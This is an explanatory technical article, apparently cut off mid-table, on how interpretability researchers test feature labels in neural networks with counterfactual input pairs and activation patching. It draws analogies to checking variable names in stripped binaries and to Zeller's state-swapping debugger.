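# Counterfactual input pairs and interchange interventions for testing feature labels

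## What a feature label claims, and how reverse engineers check names in binaries

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it produces its outputs. Much of their work is naming parts of the network. For example, a researcher notices that some part of a language model becomes active on sentences about Tokyo and Seoul, labels it "Asia", and from then on assumes that it represents the continent. The label is a guess, and it can be wrong even if it fits every example that prompted it.

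Researchers check such names in two ways. They give the network pairs of inputs that differ in the named variable and in as little else as possible (counterfactual input pairs). They also copy the named part's activations from one run of the network into another, to see whether the output changes as it should if the name is right (an interchange intervention, or activation patching). People who reverse engineer software without its source code use very similar checks, which are easier to picture.

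### The parts of a network that carry labels

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. The numbers the layers produce for a particular input are called activations, while the network's parameters are set in training and stay the same for every input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probability of each possible next token.

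Here, a feature is any part of this internal state that carries a label. It can be a single neuron, which is one number inside a layer, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of many numbers. A direction's value on a given input is how far the activation vector extends along it. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that networks represent many of the variables in their computation as directions. Several directions together span a subspace. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature simply as a subspace and leaves it to experiments to determine whether a given subspace means anything to a human reader.

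Another kind of candidate comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a dictionary of units called latents, with only a few active at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and sparsity but does not name the latents, so a person or another language model has to name them afterwards, usually by reading the passages on which each latent is most active.

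### Three claims in one label

Someone who uses the label "Asia" to monitor or edit a model relies on more than that one word suggests. Write V for the labelled variable (here the continent), W for a correlate, meaning a variable that usually changes together with V, and f(x) for the feature's value on input x. The label then amounts to three claims:

- Reading: f(x) changes when V changes and the rest of the input stays the same.
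- Use: later layers rely on f(x) for V. If a researcher replaces f(x) with the value it takes on an input with a different V, the output changes as though V itself had changed.
- Exclusion: neither of these holds of W. Changing W alone leaves f(x) where it was, and replacing f(x) leaves alone whatever in the output depends on W and not on V.

A variable can be readable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a small network in which a probe (a classifier that learns to predict a variable from activations) finds information that plays no causal role in the network. A feature that the network does use can also carry more than its label names. For example, a feature labeled "continent" might also carry the local language, so that replacing it changes both "Asia" to "Europe" and Japanese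 to French. The label would still pass a test that checked only continents.

All of this assumes that the label picks out a variable, and many labels barely do. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined labels that GPT-4 wrote for some 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, in a project by Steven Bills and colleagues. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". Another problem is ambiguity. One label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't specify whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. Until someone decides, the neuron's response to a question mark can't contradict the label.

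### Why top-activating examples cannot settle exclusion

Suppose the passages that activate a feature most strongly mention Tokyo, Seoul, Beijing and Bangkok. All four are Asian capitals where the main local language uses a non-Latin script, so "Asia", "capital city" and "non-Latin script" fit the list equally well. Osaka, Jakarta and Athens would help distinguish these labels, but a list of top examples can only include what the training text happened to contain. If Jakarta is missing, the feature may not respond to it, or may respond slightly less strongly, or the text may rarely mention it. Athens might happen to appear on the list and refute "Asia", but the list cannot rule out a property that always accompanied the labelled one in the text.

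Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can test whether a model treats sentiment and topic as independent without observing cases where one changes and the other does not. They sort evidence by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates associations (A correlates with B) from the effects of interventions (changing A changes B) and from counterfactuals (for this very input, changing A would have changed B). A label that predicts when a feature activates on fresh text has only associational support, however well it predicts. In a pilot annotation of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some writers use loosely, so the figure reflects wording as much as unsound results.

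Scores for labels have the same weakness as the examples used to compute them. In the GPT-4 project, the score measured how well GPT-4, given only the label, could simulate the neuron's activation on ten passages, five top-activating and five random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is false, but the top five passages all contain "2000", so the mistake can show only if "2001" occurs in one of the random five. If a fraction p of passages contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p for small p. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance is about 0.5%. The chance of catching a label that names a correlate is about as low, since the passages that would expose the mistake are also rare in ordinary text.

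Huang and colleagues then wrote test sentences for 300 of the best-scored labels. The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that their labels covered, and only 50% of the inputs on which they fired fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this top group, the original score had almost no correlation (−0.1) with how well a label did on these tests.

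The use claim fared worse. When Huang and colleagues picked groups of neurons by their labels and swapped their values between inputs, the output changed about as often as with randomly picked neurons on most tasks, except those with labels about numbers. GPT-2 XL is an old, small model and the labels come from an early method, so the percentages may not hold for current models and methods. The sampling problem, however, arises wherever a score comes from top examples plus a handful of random ones.

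### Checking a name in a stripped binary

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, and its architecture to the exotic virtual machine that runs the program. In this comparison, activations correspond to the program's memory, and a neuron or direction corresponds to a variable stored there. Reverse engineers face the same naming problem with a stripped binary, which is a compiled program without the original names of its functions and variables.

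Imagine an analyst with the stripped firmware of a router. The machine code writes a number to a certain memory location soon after a packet arrives, and later compares that number with 1,500, the usual upper limit for the contents of an Ethernet frame. The analyst guesses that the location holds the packet's length and renames it "packet_len". To check the name, the analyst can proceed as follows:

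1. Craft two packets that are identical except that one is 60 bytes long and the other, with extra padding, 100.
2. Set a breakpoint, an instruction at which the debugger halts the program, just after the write. Send both packets and read the location each time. Values of 60 and 100 fit the name.
3. Send several 60-byte packets with different senders and contents. The location should show 60 every time.
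4. Send the 100-byte packet again, overwrite the 100 with 60 at the breakpoint, and let the program continue. If the name is right, the router now handles the packet as though it were 60 bytes long. If it still forwards all 100 bytes, the location probably holds a spare copy that this part of the program never consults.

Reading the location on the two lengths tests the reading claim, overwriting it tests the use claim, and the packets of equal length partly test the exclusion claim. Many packet formats include a header field that declares the length, which is separate from the number of bytes that actually arrived. The two agree in every well-formed packet, so all four steps could succeed with either of them in the location. To tell them apart, the analyst needs a malformed packet, such as one whose header declares 100 bytes but which carries 60. The difference matters in practice because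 a program that relies on the declared length may read past the end of what it received. Building text inputs that separate a variable from its correlates takes more ingenuity than editing a header.

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) watched 16 experienced reverse engineers re-create a recent piece of their own work. The participants typically began by listing a program's strings and API calls (its calls to functions in outside libraries or the operating system), scanned the parts that looked promising, and then ran small experiments to test specific guesses. Thirteen checked guesses by running the code under chosen conditions, and 12 used a debugger to do this. Fourteen renamed variables as they worked. Only five altered the binary itself, mostly to steer it down a particular path. One of them changed a piece of malware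 so that its check for a debugger always came back negative.

Votipka and colleagues warn that the counts may be too low, since a participant who did not mention a technique may still use it. The router procedure combines techniques that are each ordinary practice, but the study contains no evidence that analysts routinely apply all of them to every name. Often a name only has to be good enough for the analyst to keep reading.

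### Swapping state between a passing and a failing run

Overwriting a length with 60 is simple because the analyst knows what 60 means. When the state is more complicated, the analyst can copy a value from another run of the same program. Andreas Zeller (2002) built an automatic debugging method on this idea in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*. His main example was a version of the GNU C compiler that crashed on one source file but compiled another that differed only by the characters "+1.0".

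Zeller's prototype halted both runs at the same point, compared their memory, and copied some of the differing values from the failing run into the passing one. Then it let the passing run continue. If the compiler crashed at the same place as in the failing run, the cause lay among the copied values. If it finished normally, those values were not enough to cause the failure. Any other outcome counted as unresolved. The algorithm repeatedly split the set of differences, narrowing it to the smallest set that still determined whether the compiler crashed.

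Midway through the compilation, the two runs differed in 871 places. The first attempt copied 436 values at once, and the compiler aborted with an error about inconsistent state. Copying smaller sets allowed the search to continue, and after 44 tests only one difference remained, a node for an addition in the compiler's internal representation of the source file. Shortly before the crash, the runs differed in 1,224 places, and 15 tests narrowed these to one pointer, which turned a tree into a loop and made the compiler recurse endlessly.

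Interpretability researchers now perform the same basic operation on networks. To test a label, they start with a location and a name, whereas Zeller started with a difference in behaviour and searched for the location responsible for it. Finding the location did not give him a good name for it. At one point the prototype reported the addition node as an item at the end of a long chain of "next" pointers in an undo list, and Zeller called choosing a suitable name for a memory location an open research issue.

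He also found limits that apply to interchange interventions. A swap can isolate a variable only if the variable exists in both runs and its value differs between them. Copied values can also be inconsistent with the state around them. Copying a raw memory address from one run into the other made the second run crash immediately, so the prototype had to reconstruct whole data structures. *Comparative Causality*, by Sumner and Zhang, later introduced an execution model designed to keep the replaced state from becoming entangled with the original.

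### Where the comparison breaks down

Crafted inputs, breakpoints and overwriting all transfer directly to networks. A researcher can stop a network after any layer, read the vector at any token position, replace it and let the remaining layers run. In one respect, networks are easier to study than malware, which is deliberately written to be hard to debug. Geiger and colleagues point out that networks are closed and controlled systems, in which the experimenter can observe and manipulate everything.

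A feature in a neural network is harder to locate than a packet's length, which sits in a few bytes at one address. In GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity best matched a concept could account for 80% of the causal effect, but that 20% was still hundreds of neurons. Zeller had expected his own method to struggle with numerical programs, where a large part of the state decides the outcome, and a neural network is such a program. A failed swap may therefore mean either that the label is wrong or that the researcher drew the feature's boundary in the wrong place.

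Activations also lack types. An analyst who reads 60 and then 100 as the packet grows can rule out a checksum or a timestamp from those values alone, even though either would also change. An activation that moves from 0.3 to 2.1 could equally reflect the continent, the script or the local language. A researcher also cannot write "Europe" into a feature directly, because nobody knows in advance which numbers would represent it. The researcher usually has to take the value from a run on a European city, which brings along anything else the feature encodes about that city.

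Effects in a language model also vary by degree. The router forwards either 60 bytes or 100, but a swap in a language model might raise the probability of "Europe" from 2% to 30% and leave "Asia" as the most likely answer, so researchers have to decide whether that change is large enough to count. Zeller could rely on the rest of the program to filter out bad tests, because a compiler in an impossible state tends to abort and the method then discards the test. But a language model given an internal state that no real input would produce still returns a probability for every token, and the result can look like an ordinary answer.

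Reverse engineers can usually settle a dispute over a name in software. They seldom have the source code, but somebody wrote it, and there is often a specification or another implementation to compare with. A participant in the study by Votipka and colleagues suspected that a piece of malware used the encryption algorithm Blowfish, so he ran the malware and an open-source Blowfish on the same file of zeros and compared the results. In Zeller's case, the compiler's developers fixed the error at the place he had located with his method. By contrast, nobody wrote down the variables of a trained network, and it may have none that match a human word exactly. Two researchers who disagree about whether a feature stands for "Asia" or for "non-Latin script" can only test the network again with better-chosen inputs.

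## Input pairs that separate the labelled variable from its correlates

To decide between the labels "Asia" and "non-Latin script", a researcher needs inputs for which they predict different results. Researchers usually write such inputs in pairs, because whatever both inputs share cannot explain a difference in the network's response.

In a label-changing pair, the labelled variable V changes and everything else stays as similar as possible. If a feature's label is right, its activation should differ between the two inputs, and swapping that activation from one input to the other should change the output. In a control pair, a correlate W changes while V stays the same, and neither effect should occur.

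A pair separates the labelled variable V from a correlate W if exactly one of them changes between the two inputs. On any other pair, a feature that tracks V and a feature that tracks W behave alike, since either both variables change or neither does. A set of pairs therefore tests the label V against W only if at least one pair separates them, however many pairs it contains.

The same input can be used in several pairs, each changing a different property. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, start from the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark. Another pair ends the prompt with "in the city of" in one input and "in the country of" in the other, which changes the fact the model has to recall. A pair cannot reveal the parts of a model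 that represent what both inputs have in common. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can expose the parts that deal with Merkel or Biden, but not a part that represents that the answer is a country.

Whether a pair is a control also depends on the label. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a feature for a grammatical contrast should keep tracking it when the surrounding words change, but a feature for a particular word need not stay active when that word is replaced. Changing "Vienna" to "Berlin" is a control for the label "German-speaking city" but a label-changing pair for the label "the word Vienna".

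### Seven pairs of cities

For example, a feature might be labelled "language", meaning the main language of the city a text mentions. The researcher puts different cities into one sentence, such as "She moved to Vienna last year", and considers two correlates, country and continent. Each of the three variables can change or stay the same, which makes eight combinations. The pairs below cover seven of them.

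| Pair | Country | Language | Continent | A "language" feature should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris / Lyon | same | same | same | ignore it |
| Vienna / Berlin | changes | same | same | ignore it |
| Zurich / Geneva | same | changes | same | respond |
| Moscow / Novosibirsk | same | same | changes | ignore it |
| Paris / Berlin | changes | changes | same | respond |
| Lisbon / São Paulo | changes | same | changes | ignore it |
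| Paris / Tokyo | changes | changes | changes | respond |

The missing combination is two cities in the same country that differ in both language and continent. Copenhagen and Nuuk come close, but only if Greenland counts as part of Denmark.

The last column follows from the language column. How useful each pair is depends on the rival label. A feature that tracks country would give the same results as a language feature on four of the seven pairs: it would respond to Paris/Berlin and Paris/Tokyo and ignore Paris/Lyon and Moscow/Novosibirsk. Only Vienna/Berlin, Zurich/Geneva and Lisbon/São Paulo would distinguish the two. A continent feature would differ from a language feature on Zurich/Geneva, Moscow/Novosibirsk, Paris/Berlin and Lisbon/São Paulo. A researcher who tried only Paris/Lyon and Paris/Tokyo would get results consistent with all three labels.

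Only the language changes between Zurich and Geneva, so this pair rules out a feature that tracks only country. It does not rule out a feature that carries both country and language, which would respond correctly to all three language-changing pairs. That feature fails on the control pairs Vienna/Berlin and Lisbon/São Paulo, because it responds to the change of country. Control pairs are not enough on their own either, because a feature that never responds passes all of them.

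The Paris/Lyon pair changes none of the three variables, so it shows how much the feature's response changes simply because one city name replaces another. A response to Zurich/Geneva means little if it is no larger than the response to Paris/Lyon.

Every pair also differs in ways that the table doesn't list. For example, Zurich is bigger than Geneva, and Geneva hosts a large United Nations office. The researcher can add pairs with the same language pattern, such as Leuven/Liège in Belgium and Halifax/Quebec City in Canada. In both, the French-speaking city is bigger and has no large United Nations office, so neither population nor the presence of such an office changes consistently with language. However, a feature for "French-speaking city" would still pass, because each of the three pairs includes one. It would fail on Helsinki/Mariehamn, where the language changes from Finnish to Swedish.

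### When one variable nearly fixes another

Country and continent are more than ordinary correlates because the country almost always determines the continent. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on attributes of cities and other entities, distinguishes this case from weaker links. In its terms, country entails continent but not the reverse, while a time zone only helps to predict the country.

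If the labelled variable V entails a correlate W, W cannot change while V stays the same. This isn't a problem when the label is "continent" and the correlate is country, because many control pairs, such as Paris/Berlin, change the country but not the continent. A feature that tracks country would wrongly respond to these pairs.

The label "country" is harder to test. The Vienna/Berlin pair shows that the feature does not track only the continent. But detecting a feature that carries both the country and the continent requires pairs in which only the continent changes, and these exist only in the few countries that span two continents, such as Russia, Turkey and Egypt. Even these pairs may not work. A model may represent all of Russia as European, in which case its representation of the continent would be the same for Moscow and Novosibirsk.

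A correct "country" feature may or may not affect the model's answer to a question about the continent. Suppose a researcher copies the feature from a run on Tokyo into a run on Vienna. If the model works out the continent from the country, its answer should change to "Asia". If it has stored the continent separately for each city, its answer should remain "Europe". Both results are compatible with the label, so the researcher needs a hypothesis about how the model computes the continent before treating either result as evidence against the label.

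Researchers can make up for the shortage of real cases by inventing some, for instance with a prompt that describes a fictional country on two continents, or by building datasets in which they set the strength of a correlation. But with an invented country, the model has to take the continent from the prompt, and the feature under test may only matter when the model recalls facts it learned in training.

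A test may fail to separate two variables because it lacks suitable input pairs or because the model doesn't keep the variables apart. Many pairs separate country from language, for example, but a model could still store the two so that no feature carries one without the other. Huang and colleagues treat evidence of this as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

### Conditions on each pair

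The two inputs should have the same number of tokens, with matching words at matching positions. A swap copies the vector at a given position, so if "São Paulo" has more tokens than "Lisbon", every later word shifts, and the vector for "last" in one sentence could overwrite the vector for "year" in the other. Software doesn't necessarily prevent this. The library *reward-lens* (2026), which patches models that score answers, truncates a longer source to the target's length and then copies position by position along the part they share. Token count can also correlate with the labelled variable, if foreign names tend to be longer than domestic ones.

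The simplest solution is to replace a word only with a similar word that has the same number of tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this over adding random noise to the words, because the altered prompt is still a plausible input for the model. The restriction rules out many otherwise good pairs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) allows inputs of different lengths by marking spans of tokens that play the same role in each example. In the city sentences, such a span could cover the whole name, however many tokens it takes.

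The model should also answer correctly about both inputs. If it represents Geneva as German-speaking, then switching from Zurich to Geneva doesn't change the language it represents, and a good language feature would fail to respond. The model must also be right about the correlates, since Vienna/Berlin controls for country only if the model places the two cities in different countries. When they use RAVEL, Huang and colleagues generally keep only the cases that the model gets right. This filter favours well-known cities, so the results may not hold for places about which the model is less reliable. Researchers should apply the filter before looking at the feature, because otherwise they may be tempted to dismiss only the pairs that contradict the label.

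For swaps, the researcher should use each pair in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not equivalent. Suppose the model answers "French" if either of two features indicates French. Copying one of them from the Geneva run into the Zurich run produces "French", but copying it from Zurich into Geneva changes nothing, because the other feature still indicates French. If the model needs both features to answer "French", only the copy from Zurich into Geneva changes the answer. A swap in one direction can also succeed by accident, because merely disrupting the computation might make the model fall back on a common answer. That answer can match the prediction in one direction but not in both.

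Finally, the test should include words and sentence templates that were not used to choose the feature or write its label. A label based on sentences about Zurich and Geneva may describe only those two names or the sentence around them. RAVEL therefore has one split with held-out entities, such as cities, and another with held-out templates. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of activating examples, and as moderately supported if it predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples. For stronger support, they require counterexamples and hard negatives, which are inputs that closely resemble the positive ones but lack the property. Label-changing pairs are a systematic way to write hard negatives, because the second input loses the labelled property but otherwise stays close to the first.

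### How many pairs a label needs

Suppose a feature passes on all n pairs of one pattern, say pairs that change the country and keep the language. If it fails on a fraction p of all such pairs, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If no pair fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% for ten pairs, 9.5% for thirty, and 3% for a hundred. The researcher needs 59 pairs without a failure to get the bound below 5%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

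The bound applies to each pattern separately. If a hundred pairs are spread evenly over the seven patterns in the table, each pattern gets about 14, and its failure rate could still be as high as roughly 19%.

It also assumes that the pairs are independent and drawn at random from the population the label is supposed to cover. Ten cities can form 45 pairs, but all nine pairs with Geneva depend on how the model represents Geneva. Twenty templates that all use Zurich and Geneva are closer to one test of language than to twenty. This is a serious obstacle for the entailed variables. If the researcher finds suitable cities in four countries on two continents, and the results depend mostly on the country, n is effectively 4 and even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

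The calculation is not valid when a researcher searches through many candidate features. A feature that fails on 10% of pairs has a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of passing thirty in a row. Among a thousand such features, about 42 would pass by luck, so the researcher needs new pairs to find out which of the passing features fit the label.

### Letting a language model edit the text

Writing 59 pairs by hand for every pattern is slow, but a language model can do it for a few dollars. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the editing to test whether the text classifiers BERT and RoBERTa relied on superficial cues. The same procedure can supply pairs for testing a feature instead of a whole classifier.

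One task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, sentences with words like "never" and "not" are contradictions more often than other sentences, so a classifier may learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. To test this, the language model GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the negation while keeping the correct answer the same. Code checks that the listed negation words are gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, predicts the answer from the edited text without being shown the correct one. If a listed word remains or the prediction is wrong, GPT-4o gets feedback and rewrites the example again.

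The edit removes the negation but keeps the contradiction, so the original and edited texts form a control pair for a feature labelled "contradiction". For a feature labelled "negation", they form a label-changing pair that rules out contradiction as the explanation.

Some of these pairs are faulty. A human reviewer checked 100 edits that had passed the automatic checks and found that 94 kept the correct answer and 98 properly removed the cue. On the sentence task alone, 45 of 50 kept the answer. The other five were borderline cases, where the edit softened the original (for example, from "never" to "rarely") without clearly changing the answer. If these count as failures, a correctly labelled "contradiction" feature could correctly respond to about one in ten of these control pairs. At that error rate, using many more than thirty pairs adds little unless the researcher also checks the pairs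 on which the feature seems to fail.

A second problem is that cues occur together. When an example contained several suspected cues, GPT-4o by default tried to remove them all at once. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured effect is therefore an upper limit on what any single cue contributes. In a dataset of online comments, removing interjections together with other cues lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 24 percentage points. When GPT-4o had to remove only the interjections, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.068). The joint edits correspond to the Paris/Tokyo pair in the city table, and the separate edits to Zurich/Geneva.

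Ravuru and Srivastava also concede that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed. The author changes in every pair, because a person wrote the original and GPT-4o wrote at least part of the edited version. A feature that responds to GPT-4o's phrasing would respond to all of these pairs, whatever its label. A researcher could check for this by having GPT-4o rephrase the same examples while keeping the cue. If the feature responds just as strongly to those, it is not responding to the cue.

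Automatic editing doesn't remove the need to count independent pairs either. Ravuru and Srivastava count several edits of the same original as one example, which in one case reduced 55 accepted edits to 27 examples. The cue in that case was "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, and the test found no significant reliance on it in either classifier. Yet its average effect, 7.4 percentage points, was larger than the 6.7 and 6.8 points for two cues that passed the test on BERT with 75 and 78 examples. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. They still think that the classifiers probably ignore this cue, but 27 examples provide little evidence either way.

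### Matching images that nobody can edit exactly

Photographs and handwriting often can't be edited to change only one concept. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, define an ideal pair much like a minimal pair of texts, where one concept changes from a to b and all others keep their values. But a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, and a collection of images rarely contains two that differ only in the digit.

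Sonthalia and colleagues instead look for the closest available pairs. They take equal numbers of images of 2 and 3 and run them through the network to get an embedding, a vector that summarises each image. Then they match every 2 to a different 3 so that the total distance between matched embeddings is as small as possible. In symbols, they choose the one-to-one matching π that minimises

Σₖ ‖eₖ − e′π(k)‖

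where eₖ is the embedding of the k-th 2 and e′π(k) is the embedding of the 3 matched to it. Mathematicians call this a linear assignment problem, and standard algorithms solve it exactly. Minimising the total matters because pairing each 2 with its nearest 3 could use the same 3 many times.

The method assumes that inputs with similar embeddings are alike in everything but the digit. Even where this is true, matching can only equalise properties whose values overlap between the two sets. If every 2 in the collection were written with a thin pen and every 3 with a thick one, stroke width would change in every pair, however good the matching. Researchers who rely on matched pairs should therefore first compare the two sets on each suspected correlate.

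Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 vision models to see whether the differences between embeddings of matched images pointed in a more consistent direction than those between randomly drawn images. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits or photographs of raised fingers, they found a consistent direction from 2 to 3 in every model. The comparison with random images rules out chance, but the direction could still represent something else that always differs between the 2s and the 3s. Among handwritten digits, the numeral's shape always changes with the number, so no matching of digits can separate the two.

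Images of fingers, dots and spheres can separate number from the shape of a numeral, because they also come in twos and threes but don't share the numerals' shapes. Across all the models, the direction from 2 to 3 carried over from one kind of image to another in only 47% of tests. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, it did no better than random in 8 of the 12 transfers between kinds, whereas in a CLIP model, which learns from images with captions, it carried over in all 12. A direction labelled "three" after a test on matched digits could therefore represent the number in one model and little more than the shape of a numeral in another.

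## Reading a feature's activation on paired inputs

The cheapest test changes only the input. The researcher runs the network on both inputs of a pair, x₁ and x₂, reads the feature each time and takes the difference:

Δ = f(x₂) − f(x₁)

A pair counts as moving the feature if the size of Δ exceeds a threshold. The researcher then reports the share of label-changing pairs that moved the feature and the share of control pairs that did. If the label is correct, the first share should be close to 100% and the second close to zero.

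Suppose the activation of a feature labelled "French-speaking city" changes on 90% of the label-changing pairs. If it also changes on 85% of the control pairs, the feature mostly responds to any change of city. If it changes on only 10% of the control pairs, the label is probably close to correct, and the researcher can check what that 10% have in common. If most of them change the country, as Vienna/Berlin does, the feature may also carry some information about the country. An average over all controls would hide this, so researchers should report the percentage separately for each correlate.

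The sign of Δ matters too. A "French-speaking city" feature should be more active on Geneva than on Zurich, and a much lower activation on Geneva would count against the label. If the feature is a subspace, Δ is a vector, and the researcher can use its norm instead.

### Choosing a threshold

Almost any edit to a text shifts a direction's value a little, so the researcher can set the threshold at the difference that only 5% of control pairs like Paris/Lyon exceed. A control share of 5% is then what we would expect from changing the name alone. SAE latents are zero on most inputs, but a nonzero value can still be a negligible response. For example, 0.5 is very weak for a latent that reaches 40 on its best examples.

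A lower threshold raises both shares, so the researcher should choose the threshold before looking at the results, or report the shares at several thresholds. Minor technical choices can also matter. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) computed a score for how well a direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones in 12 ways. All 12 fitted the same published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and whether to drop whitespace tokens. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, about ten times as much as the choice of model.

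### A graded variable: the dose of a painkiller

Some variables come in degrees. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested emotion labels this way in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. Properties unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced these raw directions, so they also removed the components that varied most across emotionally neutral transcripts.

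Sofroniew and colleagues tested a prompt in which a user has taken some amount of Tylenol for back pain. They varied the number of milligrams from safe to dangerous and kept the other words the same. The activations of the emotion directions changed with the dose. In a similar prompt, the "terrified" direction was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg. The prompts contain no fear words that could explain the difference, so the direction must respond to something the model works out from the number and the words around it.

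With a graded variable, the researcher should test several values and check that the activation rises in the right order, because a yes-or-no threshold loses information. The researcher also needs a control for the size of the number, such as a prompt about steps walked in a day, where 8,000 is harmless. A feature labeled "terrified" should hardly activate on that prompt.

The Tylenol prompts can't separate fear from medical danger, because the dose changes both. Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 12 scenarios that each suggest an emotion without naming it, including a break-in, a job interview and the death of a dog. The matching directions activated strongly on these, which makes a purely medical explanation unlikely. But the prompts are few and hand-picked, and the researchers acknowledge that the directions probably still pick up some confounds from the stories. The evidence supports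 a label like "fear or threat" better than the exact word "terrified".

### Where in the text to read the feature

Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations before the first changed token are identical in both runs. The researcher has to read the feature at that token or a later one, and the choice of token can reverse the result.

In the comparison of 1,000 mg with 8,000 mg, the early layers showed no clear difference in "terrified" activation at the digit. The difference appeared in later layers and was pronounced at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared prompts about a user who is planning an anniversary party and whose marriage has been going either "really hard" or "really good". In early layers, the "happy" direction differed most at the changed word and barely in the identical text about the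 party. In late layers, the difference persisted through that text. Negation also took several layers to have its full effect. At the emotion word, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar activations in early layers, but in late layers the activation for the negated version fell to nearly zero. A researcher who read only the early layers at that word would conclude that negation does not affect the feature.

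Many researchers avoid choosing a position by taking the feature's maximum over all tokens. This finds a response wherever it occurs, but the maximum may fall on different words in the two inputs, or on words that have little to do with the label. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, built the same kind of emotion directions in Gemma 2 27B. The relations between the directions largely matched those in Claude, but at least 52% of the directions had their highest activations on tokens such as numerals, punctuation or function words. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The labels may still be right, since earlier research cited by Hollowell found that models summarise sentiment at punctuation marks, but researchers should check which token produced the maximum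 before they interpret it.

### Latents selected for reasoning

The most thorough test of this kind concerns a much vaguer label, "reasoning". To find SAE latents that represent reasoning, several research groups have compared latents' activations on two kinds of text: text in which a model or a person works through a problem, and other text. They label the latents that differ most "reasoning features". But step-by-step solutions also contain many phrases like "wait" and "let me", so a latent that detects those phrases would show the same difference.

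Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- Reasoning specificity: it activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it does not activate on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
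- Semantic invariance: it stays stable when someone rewrites the text in a different style but keeps the reasoning.

They used two collections of reasoning text, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of questions on varied topics, and compared each with general web text. From each collection they took 1,000 extracts of at most 64 tokens and recorded each latent's maximum over the tokens. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They repeated this for seven combinations of model and layer, which gave 14 configurations and 1,400 candidates.

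This selection already gives reason for doubt, because the reasoning texts and the web texts are not matched pairs. They differ in subject and style as well as in reasoning. In the Gemma 3 models, the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents at any layer, although latents for reasoning in general should have shown up in both.

### Inserting a few words

To test for spurious correlation, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens on which each candidate feature was most active and inserted a few of them into extracts of web text. One method put three tokens at the start, another scattered them through the extract, and others inserted sequences of two or three tokens. The extracts with and without the inserted tokens form a control pair, because the cue changes but neither version contains reasoning.

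Ma and colleagues computed Cohen's d again, this time between extracts with and without the insertion, and classified each candidate by its strongest response to any of eight insertion methods. The last column shows totals across their 14 configurations.

| Class | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
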